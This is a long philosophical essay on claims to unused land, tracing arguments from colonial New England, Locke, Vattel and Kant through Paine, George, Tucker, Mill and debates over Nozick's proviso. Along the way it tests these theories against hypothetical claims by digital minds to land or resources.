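The General Court banished Williams in 1635. Cotton listed Williams's attack on the patent among the causes, but denied that his belief in native ownership was itself an offence. Many colonists, perhaps most, held that the natives were the true owners of all that they "possess, or improve". The wording in the Court's order was "possessed and improved". Requiring both would leave people owning little more than their cornfields, whereas requiring only one would let them also own the woods they hunt in.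 According to the Native Northeast Portal, an online archive, Williams bought land from the Narragansett leaders Canonicus and Miantonomo after his banishment.

### Deeds and cornfields

Most colonists bought land too, whatever they said about vacant soil. The title of Historic Ipswich's *That We May Avoid the Least Scruple of Intrusion* (2025) comes from an early letter asking John Endicott, the governor at Salem, to buy out any Indian who claimed the land in the patent. Leavenworth studied deeds from the 1630s to the 1690s for Penacook and Pawtucket land in what is now northern Massachusetts and southern New Hampshire. He concluded that these peoples lost their land "much more often at the point of a pen than of a sword".

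The early sales rested on a misunderstanding. When settlers bought Concord in 1636 for hatchets, hoes, knives, cloth and shell beads, a trader named Simon Willard pointed north, south, east and west and said the English had bought three miles in each direction. The Indians answered that they were satisfied and that the English were welcome. Leavenworth thinks the Indians took the goods as part of a greeting, but that the confusion lasted only a few years. Later sellers wrote rights to hunt, fish or plant into their deeds, and by the 1650s most wanted money instead of trade goods.

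These sales count against the idea that colonists simply occupied land they called waste. They are weaker evidence of free bargaining, because disease had killed most of the sellers' people and the Court controlled who could buy. The doctrine of improvement did not reliably protect even land that Indigenous people had improved. In the spring of 1676, during a war in which he had kept his people neutral, the Penacook leader Wonalancet returned to his cornfields near Pawtucket and found that English farmers had planted them. Leavenworth observes that settlers prized cultivated land most.

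Many New England farmers between 1630 and 1650 held land that they rarely or never used. Under the General Court's order it was still theirs, because they held it by grant. The colonists did apply a kind of use rule to one another. From 1657, someone who had occupied land for five years without dispute could have the possession confirmed, and in 1672 the Court extended this to land that it or a town had granted to someone else. An English owner could defeat such a claim by objecting in time, but an Indian hunter had no recognised title to the woods on which to base an objection.

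Acreage was also a poor guide to what land meant to its owners. In the late 1650s Wonalancet sold his summer home, an island in the Merrimack, to get his brother out of a debtors' prison in Boston. To get the 60-acre island back, he persuaded the General Court in 1665 to give its English owner 500 acres nearby.

### How much of this was Locke's doing

James Tully reads Locke's chapter on property as a set of limits on English owners, but he thinks it worked very differently in America. *John Locke's Theory of Property, and the Dispossession of Indigenous Peoples* (Murray 2022) sets out Tully's argument. Locke defined government by institutions that European states had, such as settled laws and judges, and he defined ownership of land by European farming. On these definitions the Indians lived in a state of nature and owned the deer they killed but not the forest, so settlers could take the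 forest without their consent. Barbara Arneil's *John Locke and America* (1996) goes further, reading the chapter as a defence of English colonial policy. She argues that the Indians could have escaped Locke's category only by becoming European in every important way.

Squadrito (1996), in *Locke and the Dispossession of the American Indian*, points out that Locke was secretary to the proprietors of Carolina, drew part of his income from colonial investments, and later sat on the Board of Trade. Yet Squadrito disagrees with readings like Tully's and Arneil's, and thinks Locke's view of property cannot justify dispossession. Locke rejected conquest as a way of gaining property, preferred treaties to force, and never explained how settlers could take waste land when the people living on it resisted. Squadrito also concludes that policy makers in England and America did not use the argument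 that land could be taken without consent.

Squadrito still criticizes Locke. When he wrote about knowledge, he classed Indians with children and idiots, and he passed over reports that contradicted his picture of hunters roaming an untilled country. John Smith had described well-run native governments in Virginia, with precise boundaries between the lands of different tribes. By the seventeenth century farming had replaced hunting as the main source of food in southern New England. She believes Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* did more lasting damage than his chapter on property, because educators drew on its denial of innate ideas when they tried to make Indian children into English ones.

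Both sides can cite the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which Locke helped to draft in 1669. The proprietors declared in one article that the natives' idolatry and ignorance gave settlers no right to expel them. In another, they forbade anyone to hold land by purchase or gift from the natives, so that every title would have to come from the proprietors.

The dates support Squadrito on the question of influence, since Winthrop and Cotton made the waste argument sixty years before Locke published his book. Her claim is a little too strong, however. In the 1720s John Bulkley, a Connecticut minister, cited Locke to argue that the Mohegans had no title to land they had not improved, while the colony was fighting a long lawsuit against them. Locke seems to have supplied a more respectable version of an argument that colonists already had.

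Greer provides the most useful evidence on whether Locke's theory justifies the dispossession. He points out that Locke protected the English parish common but treated America as open to all mankind. The American commons had rules too. Chrestien Le Clercq, a French friar who lived among the Mi'kmaq of eastern Canada, wrote that their elders met each spring and autumn to assign hunting places, and that nobody could hunt outside his own. Greer thinks Le Clercq exaggerated the chief's authority and the neatness of the boundaries. Even so, this looks like the sort of agreement that Locke respected in an English parish. If Locke had extended his parish rule to the Mi'kmaq, a settler would have needed their permission to fence off an acre.

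The colonists' case therefore needed a false description of America as well as a principle about waste, so their conduct tells us little about what should happen to land that really is idle. Colonists were not the only people to end title after disuse. Gabriel Sagard, a seventeenth-century missionary among the Huron, reported that a family kept a field for as long as they cultivated it, and that anyone could use it once they had abandoned it altogether. The Huron applied that rule to one another, and everyone knew what counted as abandoning a field.

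The colonial record is much better evidence about the people who decided whether land was in use. They wanted the land, and their mistakes tended to favour them. They need not have been lying. In the northeast, the tilled fields usually belonged to women, and the anthropologist Anthony Wallace suggested that Europeans judged a people's economy by what its men did. An observer who saw men hunting and ignored women planting would have sincerely concluded that nobody farmed. A newcomer who judges a family's meadow by the 355 days a year they don't visit it could make a similar mistake.

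Greer also argues that enclosed fields were probably a less important cause of dispossession than the settlers' use of the land beyond them. Early colonial farms covered little ground. Outside them, settlers hunted, cut timber and above all grazed animals, treating the land as their own common even though Indigenous people already had rules about who could take what there. If Greer is right, Cotton's assurance that English towns did not disturb Indigenous hunting was badly wrong, and much of the land went to people who were not using it very intensively themselves.

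### Vattel and the duty to cultivate

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the waste argument its standard form in international law. In *The Law of Nations* (1758) he argued that the earth has to feed its inhabitants and can't do so unless they cultivate it, so every nation has a duty to farm its share. A nation could live by hunting in the first ages of the world, when people were few, but he thought the planet could no longer support a tenth of its population that way. In his view, people who still lived by hunting took up more land than they would need if they farmed it, and they had no reason to complain if more industrious nations, too crowded at home, settled on part of it.

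Vattel's argument has conditions that are usually overlooked. The newcomers must be short of land and must leave the natives enough. He condemned the conquest of Mexico and Peru, whose people farmed, as usurpation. He also held private owners in Europe to the duty to cultivate, saying that a ruler should not let communities or individuals acquire large tracts and leave them uncultivated. This made him more consistent than the colonists who had exempted the king's forests.

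His facts about North America were no better than theirs, since he said that its people ranged over the land and did not really inhabit it. The claim that England was crowded is also doubtful. England had about five million people when Winthrop described it as weary of its inhabitants, and it has more than fifty-six million now. The English poor of 1630 lacked access to land that other English people owned, and land was easier to get in America.

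Vattel's treatment of Arab herders is the weak point in his theory. He accepted that they could live on less land if they farmed. But he held that no other nation could narrow their boundaries unless it was in absolute want of land, because the herders possessed their country, used it in their own manner and did not have to accept anyone else's laws about how to live. All of that was equally true of the Mi'kmaq. Vattel distinguished the Americans by saying that they were too few to inhabit so much territory, an argument about population rather than whether hunting is a proper use of land. The question of numbers is reasonable, but he never estimated how much land a hunting people needs. He praised the Puritans and William Penn's Quakers for paying the Indians, but he regarded this as moderation rather than an obligation.

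### Kant's refusal

Immanuel Kant rejected the waste argument in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He argued that a hunting people may certainly resist a herding or farming people that wants to change how the land is used, because how a people lives within its own boundaries is its own choice. He could say this because he did not think labour creates ownership. On his account, people first acquire land by taking control of it, and ploughing or building is only an outward sign that they have, so hunters can fully possess a forest without clearing it.

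Kant held that Europeans may settle near another people without asking if they stay far enough away not to encroach on anyone's use of land. But where the inhabitants are shepherds or hunters who depend on large open regions, as he believed most American nations were, newcomers may settle only by a contract that does not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. He rejected the defence that colonisation benefits the world by civilising people and filling empty land, saying that good intentions do not excuse unjust means.

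Kant's argument protects hunters more strongly than Williams's does. Williams argued that hunting grounds deserve the same respect as English parks, which leaves both open to attack. Kant argued that people may choose how to live on the land they possess, regardless of what it yields. By the same reasoning, a newcomer would not be entitled to the family's meadow even if crops or servers would make it more productive.

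Kant's account makes it difficult to settle how much land a people possesses to begin with. He said that a first taker's right extends as far as the taker's power to control and defend the land, and a nation that had lost nine tenths of its members to smallpox could not defend much. His rule about hunters and contracts avoids this result because it depends on how people feed themselves, not on their strength, but he didn't explain how the two rules fit together. He also offered little to newcomers in desperate need. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he had said that a country may not turn a stranger away if doing so would destroy him, which gives the stranger a right to visit but not to settle.

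### Hunters in court

In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court of the United States decided between two claims to land in Illinois. One side traced its title to speculators who had bought from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775, and the other, William M'Intosh, had bought from the federal government in 1818. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh. He held that under the doctrine of discovery, the European nation that first reached a territory gained title to it against other European nations, along with the sole right to acquire the land from its inhabitants. The inhabitants kept the right to occupy the land and use it as they saw fit, but they could not sell it to private buyers. This was the old Massachusetts licensing rule applied to a whole continent, and it had the same effect on prices, because a seller with only one lawful buyer is in a poor position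 to bargain.

Marshall could easily have relied on Vattel but declined to. He wrote that the Court would not enter into the controversy over whether farmers, merchants and manufacturers have a right "on abstract principles" to expel hunters from their territory. Conquest, he wrote, gives a title that the conqueror's courts cannot deny, whatever individuals may think about its original justice. He then gave the waste argument some weight, writing that Europeans might find "some excuse, if not justification" in the character and habits of the people they had dispossessed, and that leaving the Indians in possession of the country would have meant leaving it a wilderness. But he based the legal result on conquest and did not hold that hunters' light use of the land had left it open for anyone to take.

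Twelve years later, in *Mitchel v. United States* (1835), Justice Henry Baldwin wrote that Indians' hunting grounds were "as much in their actual possession as the cleared fields of the whites". Williams had taken the same position two centuries before. Five years before the ruling, Congress had passed the Indian Removal Act, under which the government moved tens of thousands of people off their land, including farmers. The Cherokee of Georgia had ploughed fields, a written constitution and a newspaper, and so met most of the tests that Winthrop and Locke had set, but the government still removed them.

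In Australia the British had made hardly any land purchases or treaties. The Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, said in 1889 that New South Wales had been practically unoccupied when the colonists arrived, "without settled inhabitants or settled law". That remained the legal position until *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), a case that Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people from the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait had begun ten years earlier. The High Court of Australia ruled six to one that the Meriam held title to their islands under their own laws and that this title had survived British annexation.

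In the leading judgment, Justice Gerard Brennan traced the contrary rule to the theory, which he associated with Vattel, that Europeans could claim inhabited land if its people didn't cultivate it. He refused to keep treating inhabited country as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, because doing so depended on a discriminatory view of the inhabitants and their customs. His reasoning covered mainland hunters as well as the islanders, although the case didn't require him to decide about hunters. The Meriam were gardeners who lived in villages and handed down plots with known boundaries. They had possessed and improved their land by any fair reading of the Massachusetts order, but Queensland still argued that annexation had made the Crown its absolute owner.

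The victory had limits. Governments had already ended native title wherever they had validly granted land to private owners, and a narrow majority of the judges held that this alone did not entitle the former holders to compensation. Title could also lapse if a people lost their connection with the land under their traditional laws and customs. So people could still lose their land through disuse, but courts were now supposed to judge their connection to it by their own customs.

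Courts still had to determine what those customs were. When the Yorta Yorta people claimed land along the Murray River, the trial judge gave great weight to the memoirs of Edward Curr, a sheep farmer who had occupied part of their country in the 1840s, and ruled in 1998 that they had lost their connection with the land.

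## Paying rent or losing title: theories of unused land, 1797 to 1900

Colonists who called American land waste rarely said the same of a lord's deer park. In the century after 1797, reformers in Europe and the United States did, and they proposed two remedies. Thomas Paine and Henry George would have left owners in place and charged them for the land. Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Benjamin Tucker wanted ownership of land to end when the owner stopped using it. John Stuart Mill, writing in mid-century, thought private ownership of uncultivated land was hard to justify, but he also thought a world with no wild land left would be a bad place to live.

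### Paine's ground rent

Paine, an English-born pamphleteer of the American and French revolutions, started from premises close to Locke's in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race, and that cultivation had multiplied its value by ten. Locke thought the extra produce repaid everyone for the enclosed land, but Paine thought most people had never been repaid. He argued that private ownership of land had dispossessed more than half the inhabitants of every nation. A farmer, he wrote, owned only the value of his improvements and owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land underneath.

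Paine wanted a national fund to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Rich and poor would both be paid, because the money was compensation for a lost inheritance, not charity. He proposed to raise it by taking a tenth of every estate at death, and more when there were no direct heirs. He reckoned that England's property was worth £1,300 million and that about a thirtieth of it changed hands through death each year, so the levy would bring in roughly £5.7 million.

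Unlike a rent on land, this levy would fall on the trader's copper as well as the family's meadow, and only once in a generation, so an idle owner would hardly notice it. Paine wasn't trying to get land into use. He said that present owners were not at fault and that his plan would not disturb them. According to Radical Translations, a website about political texts of the period, the English radical Thomas Spence attacked him that same year for leaving land in private hands.

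Paine's principle was that nobody born into civilisation should be worse off than if they had been born before it began. By that baseline, a labourer who owns nothing can complain that his ancestors could at least hunt. But a digital mind could not have existed before there were factories to make its hardware, so private property in land has not made it worse off. It would have to appeal instead to Paine's claim that the earth belongs to everyone, but he wrote that it belongs to the human race, which does not include digital minds.

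### George's tax on bare land

The American journalist Henry George challenged the claims of idle landowners in "The Injustice of Private Property in Land", a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He argued that people own what they make because they own their own powers, but nobody made the land. In his view, the poorest baby in a New York tenement had as much right to Manhattan as the Astors, who owned a great deal of it. Nor did arriving first give anyone permanent title. George compared the first arrival to a railway passenger, who may spread his bags over as many seats as he likes until other people get on.

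George thought the price of land showed when other people needed it. Land has no value, however fertile, if anyone can have equally good land for free. The value of a better site measures its advantage over the best free land, and George held that the owner owed the community that advantage every year as rent. This puts a price on Locke's condition that "enough, and as good" be left for others. The owner owes nothing while equally good land is free, and owes more as such land runs out.

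George, in *Progress and Poverty*, considered declaring all land public and leasing it to the highest bidders, but he thought this would cause needless upheaval. He proposed instead that the state "confiscate rent" by taxing away nearly all of it, and abolish every other tax. Owners could then go on holding, selling and bequeathing their land.

Suppose two neighbouring plots would each rent for $1,000 a year with nothing on them, and the state charges each owner $900 of that. One owner has built a house that brings in another $3,000 a year, and keeps $3,100 after the charge. The other has left her plot empty and loses $900 a year, but would make $100 a year by letting it to a builder. She could also sell, but at an interest rate of 5% the charge lowers the plot's price from about $20,000 to about $2,000, because a buyer would keep only $100 of the rent each year.

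She would gain $1,000 a year by renting out the plot, with or without the tax. An owner who kept careful count of the rent she was missing would have rented it out already. The tax puts pressure on owners who don't count the missed rent, because they now need cash to pay it. It also puts pressure on speculators by reducing what they gain from waiting. If site rents doubled over ten years, the untaxed plot would rise in price by $20,000. The taxed plot would rise by only $2,000, and its owner would have paid at least $9,000 in tax over that time.

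Under George's tax, the assessor only estimates the rent the bare site would bring, which he can check against rents nearby. He doesn't have to decide whether the land is being wasted, whereas the Massachusetts General Court had to judge what counted as improving a wood and had an interest in the answer. The family with the meadow could keep it by paying the tax, without proving that walking is a use. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as attachment. A poorer family that loved its meadow might have to sell once newcomers had bid up the rent, while a rich family could keep a meadow it barely cared for.

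George would probably have welcomed that sale. In *Effects of the Remedy*, a later part of *Progress and Poverty*, he looked forward to opening hundreds of thousands of acres of English parks, deer preserves and shooting grounds to cultivation. The owner of a row of tumbledown shanties would pay as much tax as if a grand hotel stood there. The owner of the decaying house would therefore pay tax on the site, but George would let her destroy the building, since people may "enjoy or destroy" what labour has produced. The copper trader would owe nothing for the same reason, as George would tax a copper mine but not copper that miners had already dug and refined.

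The scheme remains open to challenge on whether anyone can separate the value of land from the value of work done on it. *Principles of Political Economy with some of their Applications to Social Philosophy* (1848), by the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill, gives the example of the Bedford Level, which produced little or nothing until people drained it. George replied that when old improvements could no longer be told apart from the land, they became part of it and the common right prevailed. Paine had said that, historically, the farmer's right had instead absorbed everyone else's. George's assessor can usually estimate the land value of a city plot from the price of an empty one next door, but would find a drained fen much harder to assess.

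The other challenge is about compensation, since the tax in the example takes $18,000 off the value of each plot. Mill held that the state could take land for the public good, but only if it paid the full value, and more where owners were specially attached to the land. George answered, in a passage reprinted on the website Wealth and Want, that a person who innocently buys land that turns out to belong to someone else gets nothing from the courts. The comparison is weak because the state never endorsed the seller's title in that case, but had recognised and enforced the landowners' titles for centuries. In *Programme of the Land Tenure Reform Association, with an Explanatory Statement* (1871), Mill proposed taxing only future unearned increases in rent. This would be much fairer to a family that had paid the market price for its meadow, though a rise in rent caused by newcomers' bids would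 still be taxable.

### Title that ends with use

In *What is Property* (1840), the French anarchist Proudhon complained that the law let an owner leave his crops to rot, sow his field with salt or turn his vegetable garden into a park, and provided no way to tell use from abuse. He distinguished property, which a landlord has, from possession, which a tenant has, and wanted to abolish the landlord's title and keep only possession.

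Proudhon's model was a theatre, an image he took from Cicero. The theatre is common to all, but each seat belongs, for the moment, to whoever is sitting in it. He added that nobody can sit in the pit, the boxes and the gallery at once without having three bodies, like the giant Geryon in Greek myth, so possession tends towards equality. A digital mind could run copies of itself in all three places, so this limit would not hold it back, and somebody would have to decide whether to count the copies as one spectator or three.

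Tucker, the American anarchist who translated Proudhon's book, worked out what the rule would mean for houses and shops. He wanted voluntary associations, in place of the state, to protect people's land, and they would simply decline to protect land its holder was not using. Steven Byington, a supporter of George, pressed him on the details from 1894. The replies, which Tucker (1926), in *Occupancy and Use Versus the Single Tax*, collects, are unusually definite:

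- A holder must both occupy the land and use it. Hiring workers to cover it with buildings is not enough.
- If one man builds a house and lets it to another, the tenant becomes the owner of the house and the land.
- Someone whose building stands on land that has passed to another occupant must remove it on demand or lose it.

On this account the Astors occupied hardly any of the land they owned in New York. The empty house would go to whoever moved in. The family would have trouble keeping the meadow, since a few walks a year hardly amount to occupying it. Tucker's rule might even apply to the copper. He said that if a material is in limited supply and other people need it to live, nobody may withhold more of it than he can personally use merely because he has put labour into it. Copper would have to be much scarcer than it is for this to apply, but unlike George, Tucker didn't exempt goods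 just because somebody had made them.

Tucker regarded George's tax as robbery. In *Land Occupancy and its Conditions* (1887), he answered a reader who thought that people on the best sites should pay for their advantage. Tucker conceded that it was unfair for them to keep gains they had not earned, but thought the public had not earned them either. He expected competition to pass most of the gain on to customers. For example, druggists in lower Manhattan, once free of rent, would cut their prices to compete with one another. He admitted that this would work less well for mines, because the owner of a rich seam sells coal at the same price as everyone else. A newcomer shut out of the best land would therefore benefit mainly through lower prices.

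### Absences, savings and tenants

A coat left on a theatre seat during the interval usually shows that the seat is taken. Land has no equally clear sign that an absent occupant still holds it. A field may lie fallow, a sailor may be away for two years, and a family may leave its house for months while a child is in hospital. To deal with such cases, Tucker proposed that associations register titles and juries settle disputes. If a jury could not agree, the registered holder would count as the occupant.

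The register solves the sailor's problem by letting a name on a list protect land that nobody is using, which makes the rule more like ordinary ownership. If juries look past the register to what people do with the land, they have to decide what counts as use, as did the colonists who saw no farming in New England. But Tucker said the system could not start until nearly everyone accepted it, and a rule of this kind seems to have worked among the Huron, where everybody knew what counted as abandoning a field.

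Another problem is protecting savings invested in land. Mill pointed out that draining and fencing cost money at once and pay it back over many years, so a farmer will not do the work if strangers will get the benefit. George answered in *Private Property in Land Inconsistent with the Best Use of Land* that improvers need security for their improvements, which they can have without owning the land. He noted that tenants farmed most of Great Britain and that most of London's buildings stood on leased ground. Tucker couldn't use this reply, because under his rule an old farmer who moved in with her daughter would lose the barn she had built as well as the field. She could perhaps sell before leaving, but a buyer who waited until she had gone would not have to pay anything.

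Tenants are the most awkward case for Tucker's rule, which seems designed to help them. If letting a house means losing it, nobody will build one to let, as Tucker himself said. He thought people would not need landlords once the state stopped restricting banking, because they could borrow cheaply and build for themselves. If credit stayed expensive, the poorest people would suffer most. Similarly, if the rule covered digital minds, they might own a data centre as soon as they started running in it, and nobody would have much reason to build the next one.

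### Mill on wild land

Mill thought that owning land was justified only so far as the owner improved it. Nobody had made the land, and it was a hardship to be born and find "no place left for the new-comer". He was especially angry with two dukes who had shut the public out of many square miles of the Highlands to keep people from disturbing wild animals. He wrote that where the owner doesn't intend to cultivate land, "no good reason can in general be given for its being private property". He thought that anyone still allowed to own such land held it on the condition that he did not deprive others of any benefit they could have had if nobody owned it.

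In the fourth book of *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill described a world in which farmers had ploughed up every flowery waste, rooted out every hedgerow and cultivated every quarter-acre. He thought it a miserable prospect. People need solitude, he argued, and solitude amid natural beauty inspires thoughts that society would suffer without. If the earth had to lose all this merely to support "a larger, but not a better or a happier population", he hoped that people would stop increasing their numbers long before they had to.

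The two passages are compatible up to a point, because in the first Mill asked who may own wild land and in the second whether any should remain. Land can stay wild without being private, and he wanted the dukes to give walkers access. He would probably have let the family leave its meadow unploughed but asked it to let walkers in, subject to the exception he made for an owner's privacy.

They fit less well once many people want the same land. A hillside open to everyone may offer no solitude, and the wild animals Mill did not want to lose may need protection from visitors, which was the dukes' excuse. Somebody has to be able to keep people out, but it need not be a private owner, as one of George's examples shows. On the seal islands of Alaska, a barking dog could drive the herds away for good, so the United States kept the land and leased the hunting to a single company that was required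 to keep quiet.

Mill's condition on owners is a bigger problem. If nobody owned the meadow, a newcomer could build a server hall there, so the family is depriving the newcomer of a good. Applied to one wild acre after another, the condition would eventually leave no wild land, which is the outcome Mill dreaded. To keep both views, he needs the community to decide that some land will stay wild whatever anyone could build there. His theory allows this, because he let the legislature deal with land as the general interest required and counted solitude as part of that interest. But the theory protects wild country in general, not the family's title. If parliament decided that the country had enough meadows, the family would be left with only a claim to generous compensation.

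Mill also assumed that the extra people would be no better or happier than those already there. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries would be happier by definition, so an objection that rests on this assumption would not apply to them. But Mill had another reason for resisting growth, which was that he saw little to desire in a larger population even if it did no harm.

Mill also wrote that one of the most binding of all obligations is not to bring children into the world unless they can live in comfort while young and have a good chance of supporting themselves afterwards. Locke had no rule for somebody who creates a million needy claimants in an afternoon. Under Mill's rule, whoever copied the minds should have secured their electricity first, so the minds would turn to that person for help before the family with the meadow.

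## Enough and as good since 1974: worse off than what?

Mill judged the owners of wild land by whether their hold on each hillside deprived other people of a benefit. Robert Nozick looked at a person's whole position instead, so cheaper bread could make up for the loss of a hillside. Since he published his theory in 1974, philosophers have argued mostly about the baseline, the situation that people's present position should be compared with to decide whether an appropriation made them worse off.

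### The only water hole

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, held that taking an unowned thing does not create a lasting property right if it worsens the position of people who are "no longer at liberty to use the thing". Someone who would break this rule may still take the thing if he compensates them. Nozick did not count some losses, such as losing the chance to appropriate the thing.

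Nozick counted only the loss of use, because also counting the lost chance to claim land leads to a regress. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean 'Enough-and-as-Good' Proviso*, explains the regress with a newcomer who arrives after all the land has been claimed. If the newcomer has a valid complaint, the last person to claim land did wrong, since she left nothing for him. But then the person before her had left her nothing she could rightfully take, so he did wrong too, and so on back to the first person to claim land.

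When someone claims a thing as property, Nozick measured the loss to others against a world in which the thing had stayed open to everyone. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher and one of Nozick's sharpest critics, illustrates the rule fairly in *Self Ownership* (1986). Someone encloses a common beach, picks up the litter every night and charges a dollar a day. If everyone who used the beach would rather pay a dollar for the clean one than visit the dirty one for free, the enclosure passes Nozick's test.

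The family with the meadow has done nothing like picking up litter, so it has to point to the benefits of property in general. Nozick thought a society with private property produces so much more than the baseline that an owner could breach the proviso only in a catastrophe or on something like a desert island. In *Initial Appropriation*, the economist David Friedman similarly concludes that owners might owe some compensation to anyone who would be better off if all land were an unowned commons, but very little, because that world would be very poor.

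Nozick's main example of a breach is appropriating the only water hole in a desert and charging whatever one likes. Someone who owns one hole among many also may not charge what he likes if all the others dry up through no fault of his. Nor may the owner of the only island in an area order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser. Nozick held that the owner's title never included a right to do such things, so the emergency does not override any right.

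For the same reason, the proviso applies to buyers as well as first takers. If nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may appropriate some of it and buy the rest, even if every sale was honest. Nozick wrote that each title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso. He doubted that anyone would buy up everything, because each purchase would raise the price of what remained.

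Need alone does not trigger the rule. Nozick imagined a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Patients may die without it, but he has not deprived them of anything, because they can get the same chemicals. The copper trader can offer a similar defence. His hoard keeps other people from using the miners' work, but they can still dig more copper as long as there is ore they can reach. The defence weakens if every good deposit has an owner who won't sell.

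### Cohen's two farmers

Cohen's objection is that Nozick compared the owner's world with only one alternative. He used letters, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose A and B live off common land and each gets 10 bushels of wheat a year. A then takes so much of the land that B can't live on the rest. A organises the work well, pays B 12 bushels to do it and keeps 18. Output has risen from 20 bushels to 30, and B has 2 more than before, so A's appropriation passes Nozick's test. (Cohen leaves out whatever B loses by having to take A's orders, though he thinks libertarians of all people should count it.)

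Now suppose B would have organised the work just as well if B had taken the land first. B would then have had 18 bushels and A 12, so A's appropriation leaves B with 6 bushels fewer than under that alternative. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served". Perhaps B held back out of consideration for A, in which case the rule rewards A for being more ruthless.

The result looks worse if B is the better organiser. Both would gain if B took over, with A getting perhaps 20 bushels and B 22, yet A is allowed to keep B off the land. B might even be the only one who can organise anything. A can then leave B to plan the work, pay B the same 12 bushels and keep 18, though all A did was fence the land.

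The case in which B is the better organiser resembles a newcomer's complaint about idle land. A digital mind that could earn enough from the copper could pay the trader more than he will ever get by leaving it in the warehouse. If he doesn't sell because he has forgotten it is there, both lose. The complaint is less convincing against the family. Cohen counted only bushels, to keep the example simple, but the family doesn't want bushels. If no payment would make up for losing the meadow, the newcomer can gain only at the family's expense, and it is sensible for the family to refuse to sell.

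Cohen also wanted to compare private ownership with an equal division of the land and with cooperation under a socialist constitution. He concluded that a defensible proviso would forbid full private property, because some people would always have done better under an alternative that deserves to count. But the same test would rule out equal division and socialism, since A probably does better as sole owner than he would under either. The objection therefore works well against Nozick's choice of baseline, but doesn't by itself favour any rival system.

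Cohen's last objection is that Nozick needs the land to have been unowned at the start and open for anyone to take, but never argues that it was. If A and B had instead owned the land jointly, as two people may own a house, A could not have fenced off any part of it without B's consent, whatever he offered in return. B could then have held out for more than 12 bushels.

### Whether Locke meant a restriction

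Cohen and Nozick both treated "enough, and as good" as a restriction on what people may take. In 1979, Jeremy Waldron argued that Locke didn't mean it that way. *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property* (Layman 2015) lays out the case. Locke's words "at least where" make leaving enough and as good for others a sufficient condition for ownership, not a necessary one. Four paragraphs later, Locke considers how much people may take as if for the first time and answers only with the spoilage proviso, which would be odd if he had just set a limit. And if "enough, and as good" were a strict limit, it would sometimes require people to starve, since under scarcity whatever they ate would leave too little for somebody else.

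Layman finds the argument compelling, but he doesn't think Locke would accept whatever distribution honest labour and trade produce. For Locke, all law exists to preserve the people who live under it, so a distribution may violate nobody's rights and still be morally wrong because it fails to preserve people. Layman adds that preservation means having food and shelter and also not living at the mercy of another person's arbitrary will. When large estates cover all the land, the landless may eat better than before but depend on the owners. Layman thinks people then acquire a duty to consent to a government that can secure both subsistence and independence for everyone.

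On this reading, a digital mind with plenty of electricity could still have a Lockean complaint if an owner could switch it off on a whim. But it would have to take the complaint to the legislature, and it would have no right to seize land in the meantime. A law against switching it off would answer the complaint better than giving it land would.

### Reefs and turtles

Many philosophers have thought that nobody could satisfy the sufficiency proviso. Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that the world contains only finitely many things, so every taking leaves less for others. David Schmidtz, who addressed the problem in *When is Original Appropriation Required?* (1990) and later in *The Institution of Property*, argues that Thomson is wrong about what happens both to the things people take and to the things they leave.

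People who take land usually make it produce more, so latecomers have more goods to buy even though less land is left to claim. Schmidtz compares people today with the settlers who founded Jamestown, Virginia, in 1607. The settlers got their land free, but the poorest of us can expect to live decades longer than they did.

Things left in the commons may not survive. On some reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, fishermen who once used lures and traps began pouring bleach into the water, which suffocates the fish so that they float to the surface. The bleach also kills the coral, which leaves the fish with nowhere to live. A fisherman who wants to leave the reef to his children needs someone to be able to keep people out, because others will use bleach even if he doesn't.

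Schmidtz also describes a company in the Cayman Islands that began breeding green turtles in 1968, when there may have been only three to five thousand left in the wild. As few as one wild hatchling in a thousand lives to adulthood, but more than half of the company's did. The company also released some of its young turtles into the sea. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource is scarce, the proviso requires people to take it out of the commons.

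This is a strong reply to Thomson, but it does not justify every kind of private ownership. Schmidtz acknowledges that a group can guard a reef as well as an individual can. His point about production favours owners who produce something, and the copper would have lasted just as well in the ground as in the warehouse. The family has a better case, because people would probably have overgrazed or built on a meadow that was open to everyone. For a few meadows to survive, somebody has to be able to close them. But the newcomer wants only the site, so a ruined meadow would suit it just as well.

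Schmidtz could reply that a single holding doesn't need its own justification. He compares property to a game, whose rules may be well worth having even if a particular move has no merit on its own.

### Attas's dilemma

Daniel Attas, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, rejects that reply. He thinks critics should force Nozick to defend each appropriation separately, instead of letting him point to the benefits of the whole system. More generally, Attas (2003), in *The Negative Principle of Just Appropriation*, argues that every version of the proviso faces a dilemma. Either it is an implausible way of taking other people's interests into account, or it can't give libertarians the property rights they want. As Spafford (2023), in *When ‘Enough and as Good’ is Not Good Enough*, explains, Attas identifies five points on which the proviso is ambiguous. Roughly, the choices are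 these:

| Question | Easier to satisfy | Harder to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off in what respect? | Overall welfare | Freedom to use similar resources |
| What must not make people worse off? | The whole property system | This particular appropriation |
| Which people count? | Those alive at the time | Everyone who will ever live |
| Compared with what? | Nobody taking the thing | Somebody else taking it |
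| For how long? | At the moment of taking | Many years later, whatever they have done since |

Some libertarians avoid the dilemma by dropping the proviso. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, calls them radical right-libertarians. On their view, a newcomer has no claim, but neither do thirsty travellers when one man has appropriated the only water hole.

Spafford thinks Attas overlooked or too quickly dismissed three versions of the proviso, and argues that these fail too. In *As Good As ‘Enough and As Good’* (2020), van der Vossen offers one of them, which holds that the proviso protects freedom. In Spafford's account of this version, appropriation must not leave people dependent on someone else's will for the chance to acquire property. Van der Vossen thinks a world in which everything has an owner can satisfy the proviso if many employers compete for workers, because a latecomer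 turned away by one can earn property by working for another.

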